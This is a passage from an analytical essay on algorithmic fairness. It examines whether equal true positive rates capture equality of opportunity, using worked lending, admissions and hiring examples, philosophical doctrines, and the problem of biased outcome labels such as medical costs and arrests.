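Castro's other proposal concerns how easily a mistaken decision could have gone the other way. Suppose one school uses each applicant's best two scores from three attempts at the LSAT, and another uses only the parents' level of education. The two schools could have the same error rates. At the first, a qualified applicant who was rejected had bad luck and could easily have got in. At the second, an equally qualified applicant with less educated parents would have been rejected in almost any circumstances. Arguably, only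 the first applicant had a real chance, and the error rates do not show this difference.

Castro treats a gap in true positive rates as evidence that race may have influenced individual decisions. On this view, the gap does not measure the unfairness itself, so the rates do not have to equal any individual's chance of a positive decision.

### One person, several rates

Even someone who is happy to read a group's rate as a member's chance has to decide which group to use. The following table shows how many qualified applicants a lender approves:

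| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
| Women | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
| Total | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 60 of 80 |

The lender's true positive rate is 0.75 for Black and white applicants and for men and women, so it satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex. But it approves every qualified Black man and only half of the qualified Black women. A qualified Black woman's chance seems to be 0.75 if she counts as Black or as a woman, and 0.5 if she counts as both. Dividing people further, by age or district, would give more answers, until each group contained one person and every rate was 0 or 1. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.

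The pattern in the table comes from *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022), which connects it with an American court case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off its newest workers in a recession. Five Black women sued. The court pointed out that the company had employed women before 1964, and would not let the five combine race and sex in one claim. It feared that creating new protected groups by combining existing ones would open a "Pandora's box".

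An auditor can deal with this particular problem by checking the combined groups. If the true positive rates are the same for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they are also the same across races and across sexes. But the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, and many of them will have too few qualified members to estimate the rate reliably.

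Stewart proves that there is also a limit in principle. For scores, Stewart measures a group's error rates by the average score of its members with the same true outcome. Equalized odds then holds for every possible way of dividing a population only if everyone with the same true outcome has the same score. If each person is in a separate group, the group's average is that person's own score, so equal averages mean equal scores. Tolerating small differences doesn't help much. If the rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points in every division, the scores of two people with the same outcome can't differ by more than 5 points.

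By the same reasoning, a true positive rate is certain to be each qualified person's chance of approval only if the lender gives every qualified applicant the same chance. The lender could approve everyone who might repay, or draw lots among them, but it could not rank them by how likely they are to repay, which is what a credit score is for.

Few people would demand equal rates for every possible group, and Stewart accepts that some groups matter more than others. Which groups matter more depends on history and circumstances. Those are sensible grounds for choosing which inequalities to investigate, but they don't make any of the rates in the table a Black woman's true chance.

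### Predictive parity as the only criterion

Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that true positive rates are the wrong measure of the risk individuals face. He endorsed a measure based on such rates in 2023 but now considers that a mistake. In his view, a procedure treats people equally only if its predictions are equally reliable in every group, which is predictive parity for refusals as well as approvals.

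The original lender, with 100 applicants in each group, shows how much depends on this choice. It wrongly refuses 12 people in group A and 15 in group B, which can be expressed as a risk in three ways:

| Risk of a wrongful refusal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Among all applicants | 12 of 100 (0.12) | 15 of 100 (0.15) |
| Among people who would repay | 12 of 60 (0.20) | 15 of 30 (0.50) |
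| Among people refused | 12 of 36 (0.33) | 15 of 80 (0.19) |

The second row is one minus the true positive rate, and it shows B at a clear disadvantage. Hinsch prefers the measure in the third row, by which the lender is unfair to A.

Hinsch's main reason is that a lender doesn't know who would repay, so it can't use a risk that applies only to those people, but it does know whom it is about to refuse. He appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that a probability estimate should use all the available evidence. The third row takes into account the lender's prediction about each applicant, which the first row ignores.

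Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger can treat the error rate for innocent people as his own risk, but the security staff don't know that he is innocent. Hinsch says they don't always have to act on what passengers know about themselves. This is plausible as a rule for security staff, but less convincing as a rule for judging them afterwards, when everyone knows who was innocent. Auditors usually calculate error rates at that later stage.

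Carnap's principle also counts against Hinsch's own measure, because the lender knows each applicant's score as well as the group and the decision. Among the people in B whom it refused, nine of the 22 with scores between 0.35 and 0.5 would have repaid, but only two of the 27 with scores below 0.10 would have. The average of 0.19 describes neither set. Castro and Loi make the same point about predictive values as about error rates, since both are ratios in a population. Someone who rejects the true positive rate because it is not an individual's chance can't replace it with another group average.

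Hinsch's second argument is the familiar one that a gap in true positive rates may only reflect different base rates. The base rates do differ in the grading case, where a third of the Buddhist papers and two thirds of the Muslim papers deserve an A. But the algorithm satisfies predictive parity, and so passes Hinsch's test of non-discrimination, even though it gives an A to only 2 of 102 deserving Buddhists. Hinsch could still criticise the algorithm, because he separately requires predictions to be reasonably accurate and their effects on society to be just.

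He regards those effects as a matter of distributive justice and rejects the idea that a procedure can be unfair to a group as such. Banks lend to people, not groups, and he finds it puzzling to say that a group has been treated unfairly when none of its members has. This is a serious difficulty for the comparison of generic members, because its defenders have to explain who is wronged by the gap or accept that the wrong lies in the overall distribution.

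### A higher bar for women

In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) challenges the idea that fair predictions must mean the same thing in every group. He considers ordinary hiring in a society where past sexism has left more men than women qualified for certain jobs.

Suppose that 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified. An interview panel passes 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 20 per cent of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It passes 56 men, of whom 48 are qualified, and 38 women, of whom 24 are qualified. So 86 per cent of the men who pass are qualified, compared with 63 per cent of the women. To make a pass equally reliable for both, the employer could set a higher standard for women. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no fairness reason to make this correction.

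He presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true: unequal reliability is not an unfair bias in hiring, it is an unfair bias in criminal sentencing, and the two settings don't differ in this respect. He is confident that the same standard should apply to algorithms and to ordinary decisions. He is less sure which claim to give up, but suggests that fairness sometimes permits unequal reliability when base rates differ. He does not conclude that equal error rates are the correct standard, and allows that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness.

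In the example, sexism caused the shortage of qualified women, so a higher bar would add to an earlier wrong. Long's two sections suggest that a higher bar can be unfair even without an earlier wrong. In Section 1, 90 per cent of the A grades were correct, compared with 60 per cent in Section 2. A teacher who made the A grades equally reliable by marking Section 2 more strictly would treat its students unfairly, although nobody had discriminated against them. The case counts against Hinsch's criterion, but it doesn't support the third premise, because the objection to stricter marking is that similar papers would get different grades.

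### Whether anyone would rather be in the other group

Long's test was whether Filbert had a reason to prefer the other section. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) applies a similar test in a mathematical model and reaches the opposite result.

In Patty and Penn's model, each person first chooses one of two behaviours, such as becoming a reliable borrower or not. The algorithm receives an imperfect signal of that choice and makes one of two decisions. People differ in what they gain from each combination of behaviour and decision, but these gains don't depend on their group. The algorithm is "envy-free" if nobody, knowing their own preferences and how the algorithm works, would expect to do better in the other group. Patty and Penn prove that an algorithm is envy-free if and only if it satisfies equalized odds, meaning that both error rates are the same in the two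 groups.

The original lender illustrates the argument. Suppose a loan is worth 100 to everyone, and becoming reliable costs some people 30 and others 60. Reliable people get a loan with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, and unreliable people with probability 0.4 in A and about 0.07 in B. Becoming reliable raises the expected value of applying by 40 in A and 43 in B. People with a cost of 30 become reliable in either group, and end up with 50 in A but only 20 in B. People with a cost of 60 don't become reliable in either group, and end up with 40 in A but only 7 in B. Everyone in B would rather be in A. If each probability were the same in both groups, it would make no difference to anyone which group they were in.

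Equalising only the true positive rates would not be enough, because unreliable people in B would still envy those in A. The result therefore supports equalized odds rather than Hardt, Price and Srebro's looser criterion. Patty and Penn also use the name "equal opportunity", but to mean that people who differ only in their group make the same choices. Every envy-free algorithm in their model meets this condition, but an algorithm can meet it without being envy-free. The borrowers in the example make the same choices in both groups, and those in B are still worse off.

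Predictive parity passes a related test that Patty and Penn apply after the decision. Suppose a university's graduates from B are less likely to be capable than its graduates from A. An employer who knows this will value a B graduate's degree less, so the graduate would be better off belonging to A. If there are two possible decisions and other people's beliefs matter equally to members of both groups, nobody has this reason for envy if and only if predictive parity holds. Since predictive parity and equalized odds usually conflict, an algorithm generally can't prevent both kinds of envy.

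The proof about error rates depends on two assumptions, that only two decisions are possible and that people's gains are unrelated to their group. Patty and Penn mention medical care as a case where the second assumption may fail.

The errors in the model have a different source from those in Filbert's case. Patty and Penn assume that everyone in a group who makes the same choice faces the same random error. Moving from B to A would raise a reliable person's probability of getting a loan from 0.5 to 0.8, so in this model the true positive rate is each qualified person's chance. In Long's case, moving to the other section would not change a student's grade, because the teacher would grade the same paper the same way in both. A credit score can produce both kinds of error, because some refusals come from the lender's poor data on B and others from an applicant's unstable income.

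## Whether equal chances for the qualified are equality of opportunity

Even if the true positive rate were each qualified person's chance, as it is in Patty and Penn's model, equalising those chances might not give people equality of opportunity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, the competing doctrines broadly agree that some inequality is justified but that certain factors, such as race or family wealth, should not influence who succeeds. They differ over which factors to rule out.

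Suppose two children, Nadia and Ruth, have the same talent for mathematics and the same willingness to work. Nadia's school teaches the advanced mathematics that an engineering degree requires, and Ruth's doesn't. At 18 they both apply to study engineering at a university. Nadia would pass the course and Ruth would fail it, so only Nadia counts as qualified, and the equal opportunity criterion doesn't constrain how the university treats Ruth.

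Nadia belongs to group A and Ruth to group B. Each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them as talented and willing as these two. In A, 40 of the 50 are qualified. In B only ten are, because their parents paid for private lessons. Nobody else is qualified, and the university has 40 places:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Talented applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 10 |
| Admitted | 32 | 8 |
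| Share of the qualified admitted | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of the talented admitted | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The university satisfies equal opportunity, yet a talented applicant from A is four times as likely to get in as one from B.

### Careers open to talents

The weakest doctrines of equality of opportunity require only that no law or threat stops anyone from competing. Stricter ones also forbid nepotism and discrimination by race, sex or religion. "Careers open to talents" adds that the best-qualified applicant should get the position. Writers on algorithms usually mean this doctrine by "formal equality of opportunity". Ruth has no complaint against the university by this standard. The philosopher Bernard Williams showed in 1962 why many people want more. In his example, a society that used to recruit its warriors from wealthy families opens the competition to anyone strong enough. The wealthy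 children keep winning because the others are too badly fed to grow strong.

Even this modest doctrine requires things that equal true positive rates do not guarantee. The university could draw lots among the qualified applicants in each group, which would keep both rates at 0.8 but pass over some of the best candidates. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, describe a graduate school that requires a test held only on a minority's religious holiday. Most of the minority therefore can't apply, but a few do take the test, and it is perfectly accurate for everyone who takes it. The school satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, even though most of the minority had no chance to compete.

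A defender of the criterion could reply that the school should count everyone who wanted to apply. If 100 qualified members of the minority wanted to apply but only five sat the test, the rate falls from 5 of 5 to 5 of 100, and the gap appears. This repair is reasonable, but an auditor would have to find people who never applied, and audits normally start from a file of applicants.

Castro and colleagues also argue that an employer can be formally fair and still violate equalized odds. In their example, other employers discriminate against a minority, so many of its capable members are still looking for work when this employer offers a free and accurate aptitude test. They infer the violation from the minority's higher share of capable applicants. That higher share leads to more true positives, but not necessarily to a higher true positive rate. The example works if the capable applicants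 from the minority are also stronger on average. Suppose 45 of 50 of them pass the test, compared with 30 of 40 capable applicants from the majority. The true positive rates are then 0.9 and 0.75, even though the employer has judged everyone on merit.

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, match the criterion to a slightly stronger doctrine, which the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus". It requires that a test's errors not depend on group membership. If a test underestimates how well one group will perform, Fishkin would give that group's members bonus points. Arif Khan and colleagues say that Hardt and colleagues' criterion captures this idea exactly. But Fishkin's bonus points are meant to make predictions more accurate. When scores are already calibrated, there is no underestimate to correct, and closing a gap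 in true positive rates makes the decisions less accurate.

### Rawls and the schooling that qualifies people

John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity adds a further demand to careers open to talents. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they were born into. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich summarise the view as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". Nadia and Ruth plainly did not. In the example, where the university admits only qualified people:

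a talented applicant's chance of admission = chance of having become qualified × true positive rate

This is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in group A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in group B. The university has equalised the true positive rates, but the schools have left the two groups with very different chances of becoming qualified. Equal true positive rates therefore do not satisfy Rawls's principle on their own.

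Equal true positive rates are not necessary either, because unequal rates could offset unequal schooling. If the university admitted all ten qualified applicants from B and only ten of the 40 from A, one in five talented applicants from each group would get in. But half the places would be empty, and Ruth would still not know the mathematics. Suppose B's schools improved until 40 of its talented children qualified, as in A. The university could then fill its 40 places by admitting half the qualified applicants in each group, which would give every talented applicant a chance of 0.4. In that society, Rawls's principle would require equal true positive rates.

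The university can't just select for native talent in the meantime. Talent is hard to measure, and it doesn't by itself make someone qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tall, athletic person who has never played basketball and so is not well qualified for the team.

### Luck egalitarians and Roemer's ranks

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. Ruth did not choose her school, so they object to her exclusion, as Rawls would. Some of them also regard native talent as luck. Luck egalitarians also object when the university refuses qualified applicants by mistake, because those applicants did not choose to be refused. Equal opportunity allows the university to refuse one qualified applicant in five, provided that it does so in both groups.

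The economist John Roemer proposed a practical way to separate effort from luck. He sorts people into "types" with the same circumstances, then measures each person's effort by their rank within their type. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, give an example that treats years of education as effort and sex as the circumstance. Of the two women, Alice has five years of education and Anna has three; of the two men, Ben has seven and Bob has five. On their reading of Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects because they have the same education. On Roemer's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first for their sex.

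If the university followed Roemer and used an accurate entrance exam to rank effort, it would take the top 20 applicants from each group. It would admit 20 of the 40 qualified people in A, and all ten qualified people in B along with ten who are not yet ready for the course. The true positive rates would be 0.5 and 1, so the university would fail equal opportunity. It would satisfy demographic parity, because taking the same ranks from every group means admitting the same share of each. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a similar policy for college admissions and add that a follower of Rawls would also give tutoring and scholarships to the students who had the worse start.

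### What the mathematical matches assume

Heidari and colleagues try to show that the statistical criteria are special cases of these doctrines. They borrow a model from economics in which a person's outcome depends on circumstances, for which the person is not accountable, and on "effort", which covers everything for which the person is. A policy provides equality of opportunity if people with the same effort have the same range of prospects whatever their circumstances. To apply this to an algorithm, they define a person's advantage as

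advantage = what the person gets − what the person deserves

Suppose that what people get is the decision, Ŷ, and what they deserve is their true outcome, Y. A qualified person's advantage is 0 if the system approves them and −1 if it refuses them. An unqualified person's is 1 if approved and 0 if refused. Requiring these advantages to be equally common in every group, among people with the same true outcome, gives equalized odds, and the part about qualified people is equal opportunity. Other assumptions about what people get and deserve give other criteria:

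| Criterion | What a person deserves | What a person gets | Doctrine, according to Heidari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawls |
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision | Rawls |
| Predictive parity | The predicted outcome | The true outcome | Luck egalitarianism |

The algebra for equalized odds is correct, but the match with Rawls depends on the assumption that people with the same true outcome are equally deserving. Ruth's true outcome is 0, so under the model she does not deserve a place. Heidari and colleagues warn that true outcomes may carry the effects of past injustice, and say that anyone using equalized odds should first check the assumption. It fails for Ruth because their version of Rawls requires that what people deserve should not depend on their circumstances, and her lack of qualification does.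 If Ruth and Nadia are equally deserving because they are equally talented, the same model requires the university to admit talented applicants at equal rates, but the rates are 0.64 and 0.16.

Predictive parity needs different assumptions. Heidari and colleagues imagine an online course that ends in an oral exam, where students who fail must wait a year to try again. Software predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass, to help them decide when to take the exam. If passing is the benefit and students are responsible for how they studied, fairness requires that students predicted to pass be equally likely to do so, whatever their race.

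These assumptions are plausible for the exam, but the link to Roemer is weak. In the proof, everyone with a positive prediction has the same rank, even if the system approves 64 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, as the original lender does. The median people in the two groups have the same rank in Roemer's sense, but the lender approves the one in A and refuses the one in B. Roemer introduced ranks to correct for such differences between groups, and predictive parity leaves them in place.

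### Fair contests and fair life chances

Arif Khan and colleagues accepted the match between equalized odds and Rawls's principle in 2021, but later rejected it for a more basic reason. They distinguish fair contests, which are open to everyone and in which people are judged on relevant merits, from fair life chances, which exist when arbitrary facts such as race or parents' income do not affect how well people do over a lifetime. Rawls's principle concerns life chances, so no single decision can satisfy it. Equal true positive rates can at most help make a contest fair.

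A series of fair contests can still produce very unfair lives. One cause is what Arif Khan and colleagues call the "before" problem, in which people turn privileges into qualifications before they compete, as Nadia did. There is also an "after" problem, in which the winners gain experience that helps them win again. Nadia's degree will get her a first job, and that job will train her for a better one. An employer that refuses to train women breaks the law, but an employer that later turns them down because they lack training may not. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", and it can happen even if every later contest has equal true positive rates.

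Arif Khan and colleagues also trace the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates to unfair life chances. Unfair life chances can make base rates differ, but so can other things, and the conflict is the same whatever the cause.

### The feature that justifies an unequal outcome

Loi and colleagues, who discuss the case of the Buddhist and Muslim exam papers, offer a principle that people can combine with different doctrines. They call it fair equality of chances. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes must have the same expected benefit, regardless of their socially salient group. If J is the justifying feature, U the benefit and G the group, the principle requires that for every value j and any two groups g and g′:

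E[U | J = j, G = g] = E[U | J = j, G = g′]

The principle leaves J undefined. Need, effort and merit are all candidates, and choosing among them requires a theory of justice. Loi and colleagues present the principle as necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure.

Equalized odds follows if the true outcome is the feature that justifies inequality and the decision is the benefit. Predictive parity follows if these roles are reversed. To illustrate equalized odds, Loi and colleagues imagine a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. They assume that justice requires giving it to all the children who would otherwise drop out, and to no others. The same share of children who would drop out should then receive cash in every racial group. Loi and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that, if Black children are more likely to drop out, white recipients will on average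 have needed the cash less than Black recipients.

For a loan, the principle supports equal opportunity if the fact that someone would repay justifies lending to them. Approval only has to be worth the same to repayers in both groups. It does not have to be good for everyone, because the comparison is among repayers. But suppose two shopkeepers run equally sound businesses, and one would repay only because her parents would cover a bad month. If the soundness of the business is what justifies a loan, repayment is the wrong feature, and a lender could approve repayers in both groups at equal rates while treating people with sound businesses unequally.

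If being able to do the work is all that matters for a job, the principle supports equal opportunity. Under careers open to talents, how well each person could do the work also matters. The principle then requires comparing rates at each level of ability, not just the average rate for all capable applicants. On Rawls's view, the comparison has to be between people like Nadia and Ruth, who have equal talents but different qualifications.

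Equal true positive rates fit medical treatment well when need justifies the treatment and the algorithm predicts need, as with the referrals for eye disease in Holm's example. Heidari and colleagues also discuss patients who may need an invasive examination. They use the case to illustrate demographic parity, but they conclude that Black and white patients should have the same chance of the examination if they have the disease, and the same chance of avoiding it if they don't, which is equalized odds. Equal true positive rates fit less well if a hospital predicts who would survive for five years after a transplant. Patients who would not survive that long may need an organ just as much, but the criterion leaves them out of the comparison.

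### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

So far, being approved has been good for the person, at least if they are qualified. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine what a fairness rule does to a group when some approvals are harmful. In their model, borrowers who repay gain credit score and borrowers who default lose it. If a repaid loan adds *g* points, a default costs *l* points, and a person repays with probability *p*, the average change from lending to that person is

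change in credit score = *g* × *p* − *l* × (1 − *p*)

The change in a group's average score is the sum of these changes for everyone approved, divided by the size of the group. As the lender approves more of the group, starting with the safest applicants, the average typically rises to a peak, then falls and may end up lower than it began.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. The two-score lender approves 16 repayers and four defaulters in group B, so B's average credit score rises by 4 points. If the lender matches A's true positive rate, it approves another 16 repayers but also about 37 more defaulters, and B's average falls by about 25 points. The lender then meets equal opportunity but leaves the group worse off on this measure than if it had made no loans.

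Liu and colleagues prove that equalising true positive rates can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average score. The risk of lowering it is greatest when the group is small, because a lender then loses less by changing its decisions about that group than about the majority. A lender that only maximises profit does not lower the average if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This is plausible, since a bank can lose the whole sum on a default but earns only the interest on a repaid loan.

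The criterion can also lead a lender to approve fewer people in a disadvantaged group. Suppose that in the disadvantaged group, B, 20 people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 80 have a 0.05 chance, while in A 50 have a 0.8 chance and 50 have a 0.4 chance. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 20 per cent of B and 50 per cent of A. But it approves 18 of B's 22 repayers and only 40 of A's 60, so B has the higher true positive rate. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise the rates is to refuse about four of the 20 people in B it would otherwise approve.

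The model leaves out some of the harm of being refused, because it assumes that a refusal does not change a person's credit score on average and it looks at only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues say that a lender could add the harm of refusals to the model. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that closing a gap helps the group with the lower rate. It is a much weaker objection to the usual reading of the gap, because in the example where B's average falls, the 16 extra repayers still gain from loans they had been missing out on before.

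Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a reliable model of these effects could choose the threshold for group B that raises the group's average score the most, within a limit on how much profit it gives up. The threshold would not depend on group A, so nobody would need to compare true positive rates.

### One decision or a whole society

Supporters of equal opportunity can reply that a criterion for one decision does not have to correct the inequalities of a whole society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "equality of opportunity" as a constraint on how an institution selects people from "equality of opportunity" as a society in which factors such as class do not determine how people fare. The university selects students but does not run the schools, and it can still avoid making things worse. If it admitted only half of B's qualified applicants, a talented applicant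 from B would have a chance of 0.1 instead of 0.16.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expects an admissions rule to make up for Ruth's schooling. It does not address the graduate-school case, in which the selection itself shuts people out. It also implies that equal true positive rates would not show that Ruth had the same opportunity as Nadia, and that a gap in the rates would concern only the step from being qualified to being admitted.

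The two uses are also harder to separate than the reply suggests. According to one view in the Encyclopedia, a university may select the best-qualified applicants only if everyone has had a relevantly equal opportunity to become qualified. A university place is also an opportunity to gain qualifications, so awarding one affects later contests. The reply therefore works better for a lender deciding on a car loan than for a university or an employer that trains its staff.

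## When the recorded outcome is a biased measure of qualification

The fifth premise is that the recorded outcome, such as a manager's rating, an arrest or a medical bill, correctly identifies who is qualified. The premise can fail because people disagree about what counts as qualified, or because they agree but record it inaccurately.

### Disagreement about the target

Suppose a firm uses software to recommend salespeople for promotion. One director thinks a good salesperson sells a lot, and another thinks a good one keeps customers. In group A, 20 people do both and nobody does only one. The software recommends 16 of the 20. In group B, 10 people do both, 10 only sell a lot and 10 only keep customers. The software recommends 8 of those who do both, 8 of those who only sell a lot and 2 of those who only keep customers.

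The true positive rate is 16 of 20 in both groups under the first director's definition. Under the second director's definition, it is 16 of 20 in A and 10 of 20 in B, a gap of 0.3. All the sales figures are correct, so better records would not help decide which result to believe.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the social science term "construct" for something that people want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as effectiveness at work. Some constructs are "essentially contested", meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Jacobs and Wallach recommend stating which understanding a measure is meant to capture. They also argue that disputes over what such a construct means are about values, and that presenting them as mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

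### Agreement about the target, but a poor measure

More often, people know roughly what they want to measure but use something convenient in its place. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a hiring tool that measures an employee's quality by average salary over the past three years. If a company pays women less for the same work, this measure rates them as worse employees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who relies on references to find reliable staff, even though previous managers were quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who missed work equally often.

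Errors matter most for fairness when they differ between groups, as they can even for height. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Other measures are too erratic to be believed. Jacobs and Wallach also mention a statistical model that inferred a teacher's effectiveness from changes in his pupils' test scores. It gave the teacher, a New Yorker with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

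In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish the "construct space", the traits that ought to determine a decision, from the "observed space", what a system can measure. A university might care about intelligence but see only an IQ score. They apply the distinction mainly to the information used to make a decision. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) applies it to the outcome, distinguishing the grade a student received from the grade the student should have received without discrimination.

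If one group has lower grades, there are two simple assumptions about why. "What you see is what you get" treats the recorded difference as real. "We're all equal" treats the groups as equal in the construct space and blames the difference on how people recorded it. The grades alone cannot show which assumption is correct. An auditor who calculates true positive rates from them is relying on the first. (A biased examiner makes a grade inaccurate, whereas a school that never taught the material makes a student less prepared, which is the separate problem of unequal schooling.)

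### When a recording error changes the rate

Suppose the firm's managers rate every employee, whether or not the software recommended them, so that no outcomes are missing. Each group has 100 people who do the job well. In A, managers give all 100 a good rating, and the software recommended 90 of them. In B, the software recommended 60 of the 100, but managers give only 50 a good rating:

| Good workers in group B | Good rating | Poor rating | Total |
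|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Not recommended | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share recommended | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If an auditor treats a good rating as the true outcome, the true positive rate is 90 of 100 in A and 45 of 50 in B. Both are 0.9, so the software seems to satisfy equal opportunity. But among people who are actually good workers, the rate is 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. This could happen if the managers and the software both favour people who spend long hours in the office, and many good workers in B work from home.

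The true rate is an average over the people whom the managers recognised and those whom they missed:

true rate = share recognised × rate among the recognised + share missed × rate among the missed

For B, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The auditor sees only the rate among the recognised, which differs from the true rate by:

measured rate − true rate = share missed × (rate among the recognised − rate among the missed)

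The measured rate is therefore correct if the software recommends good workers at the same rate whether or not managers recognise them. Suppose managers overlooked half of B's good workers at random. This would be terrible for those workers, but it would meet the condition. The software would have recommended about 30 of the 50 workers managers recognised, so the measured rate would be about 0.6 and the auditor would find the gap.

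The auditor can't correct the figure just by knowing how many good workers the managers missed. If half of B's good workers have poor ratings, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.45, if the software recommended none of those with poor ratings, to 0.95, if it recommended them all. Rating errors can also create a false gap. If the software had recommended 90 of B's 100 good workers, but only 40 of the 50 with good ratings, the auditor would measure 0.8 and wrongly conclude that B was at a disadvantage.

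Managers may also give good ratings to people who do the job badly. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the measured rate when such errors have no connection with the decision among people with the same true outcome. If *c* is the share of the recorded successes who are really qualified, then:

measured rate = *c* × true positive rate + (1 − *c*) × false positive rate

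Suppose the software recommends 90 per cent of A's good workers and 20 per cent of its bad ones, and a quarter of the people in A with good ratings don't deserve them. The measured true positive rate for A is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73, when the true rate is 0.9. The software appears to treat A harshly because the managers favoured A in their ratings.

Even if managers overlook good workers at random, the measured false positive rate is distorted, because the overlooked workers count as bad ones. Suppose B also has 100 bad workers, and the software recommends 20 of them. If managers overlook a random half of the good workers, 150 people in B have poor ratings, and the software recommended about 50 of them. The measured false positive rate is then 0.33 instead of 0.2. Errors in the records can therefore distort equalized odds more easily than equal opportunity, because equalized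 odds also compares false positive rates.

### Medical cost as a measure of need

A well-known case of linked errors comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The designers assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Many measured need by cost, so their software predicted the future cost of a patient's care from its past cost.

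In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared one such model's predictions with information about patients' health that the model did not use. Jacobs and Wallach report that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Only 18 per cent of the patients whom the model identified for extra help were Black, although racial differences in health in the United States would suggest a high proportion. This happened because Black patients had more trouble getting treatment, which made their past costs lower than those of white patients with similar needs.

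An audit that used high cost as the true outcome could easily miss this problem. It would leave out ill patients who had received little treatment, and a model based on past costs tends to miss the same people. The records and the decisions share an error, as in the example of the 45 workers out of 50, so the two groups' measured true positive rates could be equal while many more of the sick Black patients went without help. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a second measure of need.

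Their study became a standard example in later work on measurement. Jacobs and Wallach use it to illustrate two tests from the social sciences. The first is whether a measure varies with something it shouldn't, as predicted need varied with race. The second is whether it predicts related facts that its designers left out, such as the patients' state of health. They also warn against comparing a measure only with others like it. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests to measure crime, but this wouldn't be evidence that any of the tools predicts crime well.

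### Arrest as a measure of offending

A court that assesses a defendant's risk wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the data show only whether the police arrested the person again. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less. Some legal scholars therefore prefer arrests for violent crime to all arrests as a measure of offending.

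Fogliato and colleagues examined how "hidden recidivists", people who committed another crime without being caught, would affect the dispute about COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that the police made no false arrests and that all the hidden recidivists were white. The number of hidden recidivists then represents the extra undetected crime among white defendants compared with Black defendants. They also showed how to drop the second assumption.

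In the original data, COMPAS flagged 52 per cent of the white defendants whom police rearrested and 23 per cent of those whom they did not. Both figures were higher for Black defendants. Suppose that some white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, and that COMPAS flagged 40 per cent of them. Counting them as reoffenders lowers the 52 per cent figure, because COMPAS flagged them less often than the known reoffenders. It also lowers the 23 per cent figure, because COMPAS flagged them more often than the rest of the group they leave. Both racial gaps are then wider than ProPublica reported. The same is true whenever COMPAS flagged between 23 and 52 per cent of the undetected reoffenders. Outside that range, one gap narrows and the other widens, so undetected crime by white defendants cannot narrow both.

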